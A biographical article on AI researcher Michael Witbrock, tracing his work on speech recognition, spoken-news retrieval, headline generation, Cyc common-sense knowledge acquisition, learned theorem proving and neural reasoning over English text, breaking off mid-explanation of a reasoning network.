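# Michael Witbrock: Career and Research in Artificial Intelligence

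## Speech recognition, news retrieval and summarization, to 2001

Michael Witbrock is a computer scientist from Christchurch, New Zealand, who works on artificial intelligence. He is a professor at the University of Auckland, where he leads the Strong AI Lab. Before that he spent some fifteen years at Cycorp, an American company that writes down common-sense knowledge in formal logic, and three years at IBM Research. In outline, his career runs as follows:

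- 1996: doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh
- mid-1990s: systems scientist on Informedia, Carnegie Mellon's project for searchable digital video
- by November 1997: research scientist at the Justsystem Pittsburgh Research Center
- by 2000: Lycos, a web search company, later Terra Lycos, where he was principal scientist
- 2001 to 2016: Cycorp, where he became vice president for research
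- 2016 to 2019: IBM Research
- since 2019: professor of computer science at Auckland

The early job titles come from *Michael Witbrock*, a speaker biography from HRNZ, New Zealand's human-resources institute. It gives no dates, so those for Informedia, Justsystem and Lycos come from his papers and the addresses on them.

### Learned and hand-written knowledge

A neural network is a program made up of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up its incoming signals, weighting each by the strength of its connection, and passes on a number that depends on the total. To train the network, a programmer runs it on examples with known answers. After each example, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts its strength slightly to make the error smaller. After enough recordings, the network can distinguish an "s" from an "f" without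 anyone having written a rule for it.

Programs can also use knowledge that people write down. A knowledge base holds facts and rules in a formal language. For instance, a program can use the rules that every dog is an animal and every animal needs water to derive that a particular dog needs water. People can read and correct such rules, but somebody has to write them first, and ordinary life takes a great many. Learned knowledge comes from data instead, but it is unreliable outside what the data cover, and it is stored as a mass of numbers that nobody can read like a sentence. Nearly everything Witbrock published before 2001 concerns learned knowledge. At Cycorp he switched to working on knowledge written by people.

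### Education and the speaker voice code

Witbrock took a BSc(Hons) at the University of Otago, according to the staff listing in the University of Auckland's *Faculty of Science* pages, which does not give the subject or year. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Michael John Witbrock* dates his doctorate to 1996 and lists his thesis as "Learning Models of Speaker Variation" and his adviser as Scott Fahlman, a neural-network researcher at Carnegie Mellon.

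Witbrock's work on speech recognition goes back at least to 1992, when he presented a system for speaker adaptation with Patrick Haffner of CNET, the French national telecommunications research center. Speech recognizers of that time performed substantially better on voices they had been trained on than on new ones. Speaker adaptation adjusts the recognizer to a new voice, but a caller to a telephone enquiry line will not sit through a long recording session first. In *Rapid Connectionist Speaker Adaptation*, Witbrock and Haffner (1992) aimed to make a machine adjust after a few words, as human listeners do. ("Connectionist" is an older word for neural-network methods.) Their system learned in advance, from many speakers, how voices differ, so that it only had to find where a new speaker lay among the possible voices.

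They named the system SVCnet, and it works in three steps.

1. A recognizer labels each short slice of speech with a sound, and the slice goes to a small network that handles only that sound. Witbrock and Haffner trained each of these networks to reproduce its input at its output, with a layer of very few units in between. Everything has to pass through this bottleneck, so its few numbers come to encode whatever varies from one example to the next. Since all the examples are, say, the same vowel, what varies is mostly the speaker's way of pronouncing it.
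2. Another bottleneck network combines these pronunciation codes. During training its input held the codes for the sounds so far, while its target was the full set of codes for every sound that speaker uttered. From a few of a speaker's sounds it had to fill in the rest, and the information for doing so had to fit through the narrow middle layer. The numbers in that layer are the speaker voice code.
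3. The recognizer receives the voice code as an extra input next to the speech. In the experiments this took two additional input units, linked to every other unit of the recognizer through two more. The recognizer's own connection strengths stay fixed, and only the code changes from one speaker to the next.

The code stabilized faster when Witbrock and Haffner fed the combining network's estimates for the missing sounds back into its input. In recordings of 120 Americans spelling words aloud, it was fairly stable after three or four letters. For most speakers, two successive sets of seven words also produced much the same code, as expected if the code describes the voice rather than the words.

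To test whether the code helps a recognizer, the researchers used French digits spoken over the telephone, 3,540 for training and 3,335 from other speakers for testing. The recognizer had three layers, which processed acoustic features, parts of words and whole words. It got 0.99% of the digits wrong when all three layers received the code, and 1.77% wrong when they received the average over all speakers instead. Giving the code to the acoustic layer alone provided most of the benefit, reducing the error rate to 1.17%.

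The drop from 1.77% to 0.99% overstates the method's benefit, because the recognizer had been trained with the code and did much worse without it. The fair comparison is with ordinary recognizers of the same kind that never had a code, the best of which had an error rate of 1.1%. Witbrock and Haffner attributed this good result to the network's taking in more than a tenth of a second of speech at once, which is enough for it to form a rough model of the speaker. The recognizer with the code got about 33 digits wrong and the best ordinary one about 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

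They called the experiments "very preliminary", which fits the set-up. A different, accurate recognizer had supplied the labels beforehand, and each code was an average over everything the speaker said, so the codes did not come from a live system. Another test, on the last four digits from each speaker, examined speed. The error rate was 1.50% without a code, 0.85% with a code from the speaker's first four digits, and 0.78% with a code from the tested digits themselves. Four words therefore seem to be enough to form a usable code, although the 1.50% figure probably has the same handicap as the 1.77%.

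In a 1993 book chapter, Witbrock and Marco Zagha described training neural networks on the GF11, an experimental parallel computer at IBM. In 1994 he, Michael Fischer and Michael Meyer wrote about how users could extend Amiga Mosaic, the Amiga home computer's version of an early web browser. He and John Mount also share credit for genetic art, in which a program evolves pictures by variation and selection.

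### Searching the television news

Research at Informedia used speech recognition as a tool and examined how much its mistakes mattered. In 1995, viewers who missed a news broadcast had few ways to see it later, and taping helped little because few people had time to search the tapes. Alexander Hauptmann, Witbrock and Michael Christel, colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, proposed in *News on Demand* (1995) to store broadcasts on a computer and index each story by its transcript, with links from the words to the stretches of video in which they occur. The nearest commercial product, from CNN and Intel, depended on headlines that the broadcaster transmitted separately.

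The system builds its library without human help. It digitizes the broadcast and transcribes the sound with Sphinx-II, Carnegie Mellon's speech recognizer. If the program has closed captions, the system aligns them with the recognizer's output to find when each word is spoken. Image analysis finds the scene breaks. The software uses the text, sound and pictures together to cut the broadcast into stories of three to five minutes, which it stores with an index. A user then speaks a query, gets a list of stories and plays the ones that look relevant. Hauptmann, Witbrock and colleagues (1995) reported in *Speech for Multimedia Information Retrieval* that all this ran on a Pentium PC. Renals, Abberley and colleagues (2000), in *Indexing and retrieval of broadcast news*, credited the Informedia group as the first to apply a large-vocabulary recognizer to the retrieval of spoken documents. The main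 alternative was to transcribe only the speech sounds, without identifying words.

Sphinx-II made about one error for every two words of news, so it was not obvious that searching its transcripts would work. In *Speech Recognition and Information Retrieval*, Witbrock and Hauptmann measured how much these errors reduced retrieval accuracy. They took 105 ABC and CNN stories for which they had both human and Sphinx-II transcripts, added 497 more stories transcribed by humans, and used the headlines of the 105 as queries. A human judge decided whether each story was relevant to each headline, making 63,210 decisions in all. They scored the search engines by average precision, which is roughly the share of relevant stories among those returned, taken at several depths of the search. The better engine scored 0.799 on perfect text and 0.645 on the Sphinx-II transcripts, keeping 81% of its effectiveness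 at a word error rate of 50.7%. A simpler engine kept only 58%.

News stories are long and repeat their key words, so retrieval can work even when the speech recognizer gets only some of the repetitions right. Witbrock and Hauptmann corrected errors at random to make transcripts of intermediate quality, and the better retrieval engine did almost as well on these as on perfect text up to an error rate of about 25%. With 2,000 more stories in the collection, results began to worsen at an error rate of about 5%.

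Much of the loss came from Sphinx-II's vocabulary, which was limited to the 20,000 words in its dictionary. When the researchers deleted all other words from the perfect transcripts, effectiveness fell by 13%, compared with 19% for the real recognizer output. This limit matters particularly for news, because people often search for names and new names keep appearing.

In *Using Words and Phonetic Strings for Efficient Information Retrieval from Imperfectly Transcribed Spoken Documents*, Witbrock and Hauptmann (1997) used phonemes, the individual sounds of a language, to recover some of the words missing from a speech recognizer's dictionary. In an invented example, the dictionary lacks "Netanyahu" and the recognizer outputs "net on yahoo", so a search for "Netanyahu" misses the story. But a program can replace each word of the transcript with its pronunciation and index strings of three to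 six phonemes as if they were words. "Yahoo" then gives the strings y-ah-h, ah-h-oo and y-ah-h-oo. The pronunciation of "Netanyahu" contains all three, so the story now matches the query.

Using words and phonemes together brought a modest gain, raising the better engine from 81% to 83% of its perfect-text score and the plainer one from 58% to 63%. Phonemes alone did worse than words alone, at 75% for the better engine. Short strings of sounds occur inside many words that are not part of the query. Wechsler, Munteanu and Schäuble (2000), in *New Approaches to Spoken Document Retrieval*, cited the 1997 paper among the evidence that combined methods beat either kind alone, and added that they required more recognition effort.

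Plain word search did well in later evaluations, at least for news. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs TREC, a series of public tests of search systems. For the November 1997 round, Siegler, Witbrock and colleagues, in *Experiments in Spoken Document Retrieval at CMU*, compared retrieval from their own transcripts with retrieval from IBM's. The IBM transcripts had nearly twice the word error rate, but retrieval from them was only 14% worse. The vocabulary problem had shrunk too. The group now used a 51,000-word dictionary, and apart from formatting slips, the only query word it lacked was "Goldfinger". They warned, however, that the gap between retrieval from speech transcripts and retrieval from perfect text widens as a collection grows, and that the test collection was too small for meaningful results.

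By the 2000 round, the organizers considered retrieval from broadcast news "a solved problem", even with 30% of the words wrong. In *Lattice-Based Search for Spoken Utterance Retrieval*, Saraclar and Sproat quoted that verdict and accepted it for news, but not for short snippets of conversation, where a speaker may say the important word only once. In their tests, a plain word search found 77% of the occurrences of a query in broadcast news and 37% in recorded teleconferences. Their best results on the teleconferences came from searching for words first, then for phonemes if the word search found nothing. Phonetic search thus stayed useful longest on material that Informedia had not set out to index.

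### Headlines from word statistics

By November 1997 Witbrock had moved to the Justsystem Pittsburgh Research Center, also called Just Research, a laboratory of the Japanese software company Justsystem. There he worked with Vibhu Mittal on automatic summarization. Most summarizers at the time were extractive, meaning that they copied the most important sentences from a document. Their summaries could not be shorter than a sentence, and the sentences they selected were often longer than average. A few programs composed their own summaries, but from templates or rules written by hand.

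In *Ultra-Summarization*, a two-page poster abstract at an information retrieval conference, Witbrock and Mittal (1999) proposed that a system learn to compose headlines from examples. They followed the approach of IBM researchers who had built a system that translated between languages using word statistics. Witbrock and Mittal treated an article as text in a wordy language and its headline as a translation into a terse one. Their task was easier than translation between real languages because a headline can leave things out.

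The method relies on two kinds of probability, both from Reuters articles of 1997 and their headlines. One is the chance that a word appears in the headline, given that it appears in the article. The other is the chance that a word follows the word before it in a headline. The figures that Witbrock and Mittal gave for "house" show how much the second kind matters: the word made up about 0.3% of the words in Reuters headlines, but directly after "white" its probability was 93%. For a headline of *n* words, *w*₁ to *wₙ*, the score is

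score = *a* · Σ log P(*wᵢ* in headline | *wᵢ* in article) + *b* · log P(length *n*) + *c* · Σ log P(*wᵢ* | *wᵢ*₋₁)

where *a*, *b* and *c* set the weight of each part. (Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities.) A search builds headlines word by word, drops the low-scoring beginnings as it goes, and returns the best headline it finds for each length.

*Headline Generation Based on Statistical Translation* (Banko, Mittal and Witbrock, 2000), written with Michele Banko of Johns Hopkins University, gives a fuller account of the work, which used about 25,000 training articles. One example is a story that Reuters headlined "U.S. Pushes for Mideast Peace". In its first sentence, President Clinton is preparing for a session with Benjamin Netanyahu, and in the second, Yasser Arafat is due to meet Clinton later in the week. The program's five-word headline was "clinton to meet netanyahu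 arafat". All five words occur in the article, headlines tend to keep such names, and headline writers use the pair "to meet". No single sentence in the article contains all this information, so an extractive program could not have found it. The four-word headline, "clinton to mideast peace", makes little sense as a whole, although each word follows plausibly from the one before.

When the program wrote four-word headlines for 1,000 new Reuters stories, about one in five consisted entirely of words from the real headline. This test ignores word order, so it doesn't measure how many headlines read well. It also counts some reasonable alternatives as errors, such as "Rehnquist" where the editor had written "Nation's Top Judge". Taking account of each word's part of speech and position in the article raised the average overlap between the program's four-word headlines and the real ones from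 21% to 26%.

In principle, the same method can put words into a headline that do not appear in the article. This would have required a table pairing every article word with every headline word, with 660 million entries and about 2.6 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers limited the program to words from the article. Word-by-word mappings of this kind later proved too weak for summaries longer than a headline. Banko and colleagues had already examined the program's failures and found some that no program could have avoided without additional knowledge, such as the different names people use for the same thing.

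By the time the paper appeared, Witbrock was at Lycos, which Michael Mauldin had founded in 1994 as an offshoot of Carnegie Mellon. He already knew the technology, because the search engine in the Informedia experiments derived from an early version of Lycos. The longer manuscript of *Ultra-Summarization* lists his Lycos e-mail address under the name Just Research, and the 2000 paper gives his address as the Lycos office in Waltham, Massachusetts, with a note that he began the headline work at Just Research. Lycos became Terra Lycos after the Spanish internet company Terra bought it in 2000. According to his HRNZ biography, he was principal scientist there and worked on combining statistical and knowledge-based methods to understand how people behave on the web.

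## Common-sense knowledge at Cycorp, 2001 to 2016

Cyc is a project to write down in formal logic the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, began it in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and it has continued since 1995 at Cycorp, the company he headed. Witbrock joined Cycorp in 2001. His previous employer, Lycos, had used Cyc to work out which meaning of a search term a user intended, but stopped that same year.

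Lenat wanted to fix the lack of common sense in expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to a narrow specialty. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), which Lenat and Witbrock co-wrote, gives two examples. One system approved a car loan for an 18-year-old who had reported twenty years in the same job. Another, built to diagnose skin diseases, was asked about a rusty 1969 Chevrolet and diagnosed measles. Their programmers had left out what everybody knows, such as the fact that cars do not catch diseases.

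Books and newspapers leave such things out too. A writer who reports that an assassin killed President Lincoln does not add that the killer was on the same continent as Lincoln, or that Lincoln was no longer president two months later. Lenat also thought that a program needed common sense before it could learn much from text. For example, in "The police arrested the protestors because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the protestors, although the grammar is the same. He concluded that people would have to enter a broad foundation of knowledge by hand, after which the program could learn things closely related to what it already had.

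### How Cyc draws conclusions

Statements in Cyc are written in a formal language, CycL. Here is a small example in its style:

`(isa Fido Dog)`
`(genls Dog Mammal)`

The first line puts Fido in the collection of dogs. The second makes every dog a mammal ("genls" is short for "generalizes to"). Cyc's inference engine, which does the automated reasoning, combines the two to derive `(isa Fido Mammal)`.

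A rule can lead to something less obvious. This one makes every mammal's mother older than the mammal itself (the name `bornBefore` is invented for the example):

`(implies (and (isa ?X Mammal) (biologicalMother ?X ?Y)) (bornBefore ?Y ?X))`

If a breeder's records list Fido's birth year as 2003 and his mother's as 2005, the engine can derive that one of the dates is wrong, even though nobody has written a rule about breeders' records or dogs' mothers. The loan program needed this kind of check.

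Most everyday rules have exceptions. Dogs have four legs, but some have lost one. CycL therefore distinguishes statements that are true by default from those that hold without exception, and the engine weighs the arguments for and against a conclusion. Some statements hold only in a particular setting. Vampires, for example, exist in fiction but not in the real world. Cyc sorts its statements into contexts called microtheories, and only statements within the same microtheory have to be consistent with each other.

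### The cost of entering knowledge by hand

By 2002 Cyc had taken about 600 person-years of work and $60 million. In *KRAKEN*, a Cycorp report to the US military, Matthews (2004) explained that adding specialist knowledge was so slow because an ontologist, an expert in formal representation, first had to learn the subject from a specialist and then translate it into CycL. The knowledge base held more than two million facts and rules by mid-2004, but Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues judged in *Knowledge Begets Knowledge* (2005) that comprehensive common sense would take substantially more. Much of Witbrock's work at Cycorp aimed to get this knowledge more cheaply, from conversation, volunteers and the web.

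### Learning from conversation

Cycorp developed KRAKEN to let specialists with no training in logic enter their knowledge in English. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the project, which ran from June 2000 to February 2004. Witbrock managed it for part of that time. Cycorp's *Publications* lists a 2003 conference paper on KRAKEN's dialogue system, with Witbrock as first author and nine colleagues as co-authors. Matthews's report describes how the dialogue worked.

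1. The user types a sentence or adapts one of the system's examples.
2. Parsers translate the sentence into one or more CycL formulas. Even the word "is" causes trouble. It expresses membership of a group in "Chile is a country", chemical composition in "Water is H2O" and identity in "Batman is Bruce Wayne", and each needs a different formula. When the parsers fail, the system shows where they got stuck, so that the user can supply the missing word or concept.
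3. If several readings remain, the system asks which one the user means. In a simplified example, the user enters "Do Americans eat dogs?" The system asks whether "dogs" means the animals or hot dogs, and then whether the question is about all Americans or only some.
4. The system checks that the formula makes sense, that it does not contradict the knowledge base and that it adds something new. For a formula that breaks the rules on types, a repair tool can suggest another statement that would make it acceptable.
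5. The new assertion goes into a separate context for that session, where a mistake cannot affect other users. At first, ontologists reviewed every entry and decided where in Cyc it belonged. Software later took over many of these decisions, and by the end most entries could go straight into the main knowledge base.

The system also generated its own questions from what Cyc already contained, to fill in details about a new concept. From the second year, it prioritized questions whose answers would let Cyc draw a conclusion using an existing rule.

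KRAKEN was tested on a new task each year. An outside evaluator, IET, ran the first two tests, and Cycorp ran the third. In the first year, graduate students in molecular biology entered passages from a textbook. The developers had expected a hard science to be free of vagueness, but the book constantly described molecules as if they acted on purpose, and CycL's terms for purposeful action cannot be applied to inanimate things. In the second year, two military specialists spent a week describing battle plans and writing rules to criticize them. They wrote several good rules, including one that flags a plan if some enemy unit has no friendly unit ordered to attack it. But the specialists found rules hard to formulate, and some disliked the system's questions, which came slowly, one at a time, and were often irrelevant.

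Kerry Hines, one of the specialists, suggested that the rules were difficult because an expert works through a series of questions and keeps the earlier answers in mind, whereas a standalone rule has to list every condition. In the third year, Cycorp built a tool that let users draw the series of questions as a diagram and write a simpler rule at each step.

The project added over 133,000 assertions, about 6% of everything in Cyc at the time. But Witbrock and colleagues wrote in 2005 that interfaces for getting rules from untrained users, including their own from 2003, had been mostly slow and "fairly ineffective". They attributed this to a mismatch between formal logic and the way people think about their own reasoning.

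### Facts from volunteers

Their new plan was to ask people for simple facts and have the computer work out the rules. They tried several ways of collecting facts. One used plain-English forms with blanks to fill in. Another searched web pages about, say, cafés for things a café might sell, and the user picked out the correct ones. Users preferred this to entering the typical sizes of objects, which they found dull. A third method ran Cyc's rules backwards to produce guesses. Cyc might guess that an AI researcher living in Austin works for Cycorp, and a reviewer would say whether this was true.

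The same guesses helped with rules. A program that learns rules needs false statements as well as true ones, and Cyc's wrong guesses were false but plausible, which made them good training material. A standard rule-learning program, applied to ten kinds of relation, produced about 300 rules for people to review. The trials gave these rates:

| Task | Result per hour |
|---|---|
| Filling in forms about terrorist attacks | 96 facts |
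| Choosing among suggestions from web pages | 609 reviewed, 414 accepted as true |
| Judging Cyc's guesses | about 240, or 60 if reviewers had to look up the answers |
| Judging machine-made rules | 20, of which 7.5% were correct and 35% needed minor edits |
| Experts writing rules themselves | about 3 rules |

An hour of review therefore yielded one or two correct machine-made rules and seven that needed small repairs. That is faster than writing them from scratch, provided the repairs are quick. But the reviewers found the work hard, and Witbrock and colleagues doubted that amateur volunteers would ever do it well. At that point they had tried only one of their methods with volunteers, and only a few volunteers had taken part.

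Cyc could catch some of the users' mistakes by checking new statements against its existing knowledge. If someone entered that Michael Witbrock was a piece of lawn furniture, Cyc would reject the statement because it contained the rule that no animal is a manufactured product. According to a footnote in the paper, this rule "may not be eternally true". Cyc would accept a false but plausible statement. The collection of facts about terrorism, the largest of these efforts, contained many errors.

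### Facts from the web

*Searching for Common Sense* (2005), by Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues, describes a program that used Google to find facts with less human help. The program started with a gap in the knowledge base, such as the religion of Iran, and turned it into a search phrase, "Iran adheres to". On each page it found, it kept the words after the phrase if it could interpret them as a belief system. This produced the candidate fact that Iran's belief system is Islam.

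The program then checked each candidate against the knowledge base. Cyc could rule out the sculptor Auguste Rodin as a founder of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, for instance, because he died 72 years before the group began. Next, the program wrote the candidate out as full sentences, such as "Iran believes in Islam", and searched Google for them. If the search found none of them, the program dropped the candidate. A person reviewed the remaining candidates.

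In one trial, the program found 1,016 candidates. Cyc already contained 384 of them, and the second search eliminated another 566. Only four contradicted the knowledge base, including a claim that Iran lies north of itself. Cyc's common-sense knowledge was thus useful for choosing questions and interpreting the answers, but it was very little help in detecting errors.

The remaining 61 facts were new to Cyc, and a reviewer found that 32 were true and 29 false. The reviewer also checked 53 of the facts that the second search had rejected, and 8 of those were true. If the same share holds for all 566 rejected facts, the search discarded about 85 true facts and kept 32. Matuszek and colleagues reported that the search had correctly identified 80% of the true new facts, but this figure counts only the 8 in the sample as losses. They were willing to lose true facts because the web offered plenty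 of other questions to try. The second search helped the reviewer by raising the share of true facts from roughly a fifth to just over half, but the results still needed review.

The trial used about 4,300 searches, when Google allowed the researchers 3,000 a day. The choice of questions was also imperfect, because they were about the things Cyc had most information on. Questions about people were often about Cycorp's own ontologists.

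### Cycorp Europe, LarKC and Curious Cat

Witbrock became Cycorp's vice president for research and was also chief executive of Cycorp Europe, though the dates of both posts are uncertain. Cycorp lists papers by him from 2003 to 2016, including *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (2006), which he wrote with Cynthia Matuszek, John Cabral and John DeOliveira. He also worked with Lenat and others on a system that answered questions from clinical researchers, and they described it in 2010.

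Several of the papers are about the speed of reasoning. As a knowledge base grows, so does the number of ways to combine its facts and rules, and most combinations are useless. Witbrock co-wrote papers in 2008 and 2011 about the Large Knowledge Collider (LarKC), a European project to build a platform for reasoning on the scale of the web. In 2007 and 2016, he and colleagues at Cycorp used machine learning to guide the search for a proof. He continued to work on this problem at IBM, using neural networks.

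Witbrock's company Curious Cat applied the idea of learning from conversation on mobile phones. Luka Bradesko, a co-author of the 2011 LarKC paper, was the lead author of two papers with Witbrock on the company's assistant, *Curious cat conversational crowd based and context aware knowledge acquisition chat bot* (Bradesko, Starc and colleagues, 2016) and the journal article *Curious Cat* (Bradesko, Witbrock and colleagues, 2017). The assistant gives users information they want at that moment and adds to its own knowledge by asking them questions. It uses an existing knowledge base and information about the user's situation. KRAKEN's users sat down for hours or days to enter knowledge, whereas Curious Cat's users contributed a little at a time and got information in return. The papers date from the end of Witbrock's time at Cycorp and just after it, but it is unclear when he started the company.

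### Criticism of Cyc

The main criticism of Cyc is that decades of writing knowledge by hand did not produce general intelligence. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called the project a "catastrophic failure" in 2015. He objected that it needed an endless supply of hand-entered knowledge and could not develop on its own.

Large language models, which are neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next, have since added weight to this criticism. Witbrock and his co-authors acknowledged in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) that these models do very well at tasks that require knowledge of the world. The models acquired this knowledge without the hand-built foundation that Lenat had considered necessary.

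Lenat and his defenders reply that explicit reasoning can be checked. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (2021) presents Cyc as AI that reasons logically and explains itself. The engine can list the facts and rules behind any conclusion. In an example from Fox News' *interacting with the common sense computer*, a user asks whether India would use biological weapons against Pakistan. Cyc's reason for "possibly yes" is that India has such weapons and Pakistan is its enemy. Its reason for "possibly no" is that India has signed the treaty banning them. A reader who doubts that India has biological weapons can see which premise to correct. By contrast, Chaudhri and colleagues point out that a language model's knowledge is mostly implicit, and that it is difficult to give formal guarantees about how the model uses it.

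This is an advantage where mistakes have serious consequences, but it does not rebut the criticism that Cyc failed to become generally intelligent. Few outsiders could check Cyc's knowledge because Cycorp kept most of it private. OpenCyc, the free version, contained only a small part and closed in 2017. Chaudhri and colleagues therefore call for a new, open collection of knowledge that people can inspect and verify.

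Domingos's claim that Cyc could not develop on its own is the part of his criticism most relevant to Witbrock, who spent much of his time at Cycorp trying to change that. He and his colleagues made some kinds of knowledge entry much faster, but people still had to check the results, and ontologists still had to prepare many of the forms and choose the relations to ask about. The methods worked best for single facts, such as the year an organization began. Progress was slowest on rules, which make up much of the general knowledge that Lenat had originally wanted to capture because nobody bothers to write it down. In 2005 Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues wrote that Cyc's original promise, to give computers enough knowledge to learn from language as people do, "has not yet been fulfilled". By 2017 the knowledge base had grown to about 24.5 million facts and rules, and people had written most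 of them by hand.

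## Teaching neural networks to reason, at IBM and Auckland

Witbrock next worked at IBM Research, on neural networks that reason. Biographical accounts say he joined in 2016. The earliest paper that places him there, *Dilated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2017), lists him at the Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. It describes a network designed for long sequences, with connections that skip over many steps at a time.

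He was a distinguished research staff member and managed the Reasoning Group, according to his slides for *Learning to Reason* (2019), a talk at a workshop on common-sense inference. The abstract for a version of the talk at Otago also mentions a "Learning to Reason team" at IBM. His HRNZ biography adds that he advised IBM executives on AI strategy.

In the slides, Witbrock explains reasoning as breaking a problem into simpler ones and combining their answers. His example is whether Honolulu is a city. In his example, a place counts as a city if it is the capital of a country or has more than 70,000 inhabitants. Honolulu is not a national capital now, but it had 351,800 inhabitants in 2016, so the answer is yes.

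On a large scale, this runs into two problems that Witbrock had already faced at Cycorp: there are too many possible steps, and too little knowledge is written in logic. His theorem-proving work at IBM dealt with choosing steps. Much of his group's work at Auckland deals with reasoning over ordinary text.

At IBM, Witbrock worked with Ryan Musa and others to build a system for school science questions that a plain text search could not answer. The system used background knowledge to rewrite each question, then checked whether the passages it retrieved supported an answer. Witbrock described the reasoning of question-answering systems at the time, including this one, as "very limited".

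According to the dblp computer science bibliography, his frequent co-authors at IBM included Pavan Kapanipathi, Maria Chang, Bassem Makni, Lingfei Wu and Achille Fokoue. Fokoue, who specializes in reasoning over large knowledge bases, led IBM's Foundations of AI Reasoning group, according to Stony Brook University's *Achille Fokoue*.

### Learning to search for proofs

An automated theorem prover starts with axioms, which are statements it takes as true, and a conjecture to prove. Many provers assume that the conjecture is false and look for a contradiction. Suppose the axioms are that every dog is an animal, that every animal needs water and that Fido is a dog. To prove that Fido needs water, the prover assumes that he does not. It follows that Fido is not an animal, and therefore not a dog, which contradicts an axiom.

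The hard part, as with Cyc, is choosing which statements to combine. Experts traditionally tuned the rules of thumb for this by hand. Some later provers used neural networks, but the successful ones first learned from proofs that a hand-tuned prover had found.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to First-Order Logic Theorem Proving* (2019) describes TRAIL, a system in which a network learns the choice from scratch. The first two of its ten authors, Maxwell Crouse of Northwestern University and Ibrahim Abdelaziz of IBM, contributed equally. Witbrock is listed ninth, with an Auckland address. The team presented the paper at the AAAI conference in 2021.

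1. The prover keeps the statements it has already used apart from those still waiting. A possible move consists of a waiting statement and a rule of inference to apply to it.
2. TRAIL turns each statement into a list of numbers, largely counts of patterns in its structure. Similar patterns are a sign that two statements may combine.
3. The network scores each move against each used statement, taking the conjecture into account. The score is **a**ᵀ*W***c**, where **a** and **c** are the lists of numbers for the move and the used statement, and *W* is a table of learned weights. Each move keeps its highest score, and the network converts these scores into probabilities.
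4. TRAIL picks a move, and the prover carries it out and adds any new conclusions to the waiting statements. The cycle repeats until the prover finds a contradiction or reaches a limit of 2,000 steps or 100 seconds.

The network begins with random choices and improves by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards for success. If an attempt fails, every move in it earns zero. If it succeeds, the moves that contributed to the proof earn a reward *r*, which is larger for faster proofs, and the others earn zero. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

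loss = −E[*r* · log P(move | state)] − *λ* · entropy

where E is the average over moves and the state is everything the prover has to choose from and has used so far. The first term makes rewarded moves more likely. The entropy term, with weight *λ*, favors spreading the probability over many moves, so that the network keeps trying alternatives.

The researchers tested TRAIL on two sets of problems from Mizar, a library of mathematics in formal logic. M2k contains 2,003 problems that existing provers could solve, while MPTP2078 contains 2,078 problems chosen regardless of whether a prover could solve them.

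| Prover | How it chooses steps | M2k | MPTP2078 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Hand-tuned | 1,922 | 998 |
| Beagle | Hand-tuned | 1,543 | 742 |
| mlCop | Hand-tuned | 1,034 | 502 |
| rlCop | Reinforcement learning | 1,235 | 733 |
| plCop | Reinforcement learning | 1,359 | 782 |
| TRAIL | Reinforcement learning | 1,561 | 910 |

TRAIL proved about 15% more theorems than plCop, the best earlier system of its kind, but fewer than E, which had been developed over two decades. The comparison with Beagle best shows the effect of TRAIL's learned choices, because TRAIL uses Beagle to carry out the moves it chooses. TRAIL proved only 18 more theorems than Beagle on M2k, but 168 more on MPTP2078, a gain of 23%.

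These totals come from the best of ten rounds on the same problems that TRAIL was learning from. When the researchers trained it on one set and tested it on the other, it proved 812 theorems on MPTP2078, still more than Beagle, and 1,510 on M2k, slightly fewer than Beagle. So some of what it learned applied to new problems, although both sets come from the same library.

TRAIL still needed human expertise, since people had designed the patterns it counted. When a neural network learned how to represent the formulas instead, the system proved only 750 theorems on MPTP2078. The next version, described in *Learning to Guide a Saturation-Based Theorem Prover* (Abdelaziz, Crouse and colleagues, 2021), used a better network to represent the formulas. The paper reports that it solved up to 17% more problems than a leading traditional prover on a standard benchmark. Both versions need problems that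 somebody has already written in logic.

### From logic to natural language

At Auckland, Witbrock set up a group to combine learning with reasoning. It was first called the Broad AI Lab and later the Strong AI Lab. According to his university profile, its program starts by distinguishing fast, mostly unconscious thinking, such as recognizing a face, from slow, deliberate thinking, such as making a plan. Witbrock argues that neural networks have mastered many particular fast-thinking skills without acquiring broad competence. He wants to add slow thinking by combining the networks with methods from symbolic AI, which works with explicit facts and rules.

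The lab treats natural language as the main store of knowledge, whereas Cyc relied on a formal one.

In the *Learning to Reason* slides, Witbrock arranged kinds of text on a scale from mathematical logic through legal and scientific writing to poetry. Logic supports precise, reliable conclusions but can express relatively little, while poetry can express a great deal but a program can't rely on what it derives from it. He proposed training networks to reason as reliably as possible in something close to ordinary language, and to report how unreliable a conclusion might be along with the explanation for it.

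The profile names ten doctoral students. Zhenyun Deng worked on splitting complex questions into simpler ones, much as in the Honolulu example. Tim Hartill studied whether small language models answer questions from memory or by generalizing. Neşet Özkan Tan turned exam questions into scientific claims for testing fact-checking systems. Qianqian Qi generated text from tables, Aaron Keesing studied emotion in speech, and Yonghua Zhu worked on data about networks. The others are Stefan Fuchs, Andrey Borro, Qiming Bao and Gaël Gendron. Bao and Gendron led the studies that most directly tested whether neural networks can reason.

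### Deduction from rules in English

Bao, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Step Deductive Reasoning Over Natural Language*, examined whether a network can learn to chain together rules written in English. A simplified problem looks like this:

- Harry is rough.
- Rough people are young.
- If someone is rough and furry, they are blue.
- All young people are cold.
- True or false: Harry is cold.

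The statement is true because Harry is rough, which makes him young, which in turn makes him cold. Reaching this answer takes two rules, so the problem has a depth of two. A statement that does not follow from the facts and rules counts as false. An inference engine like Cyc's solves such problems easily once they are written in logic, but the networks received only the English text and, during training, the correct answers.

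Bao and colleagues extended DeepLogic, an earlier network for logic programs. Their version stores its progress in a list of numbers, the state **s**, which starts out as a representation of the question. In each of up to four rounds, it compares the state and the question with every rule and gives each rule a weight. The new state is

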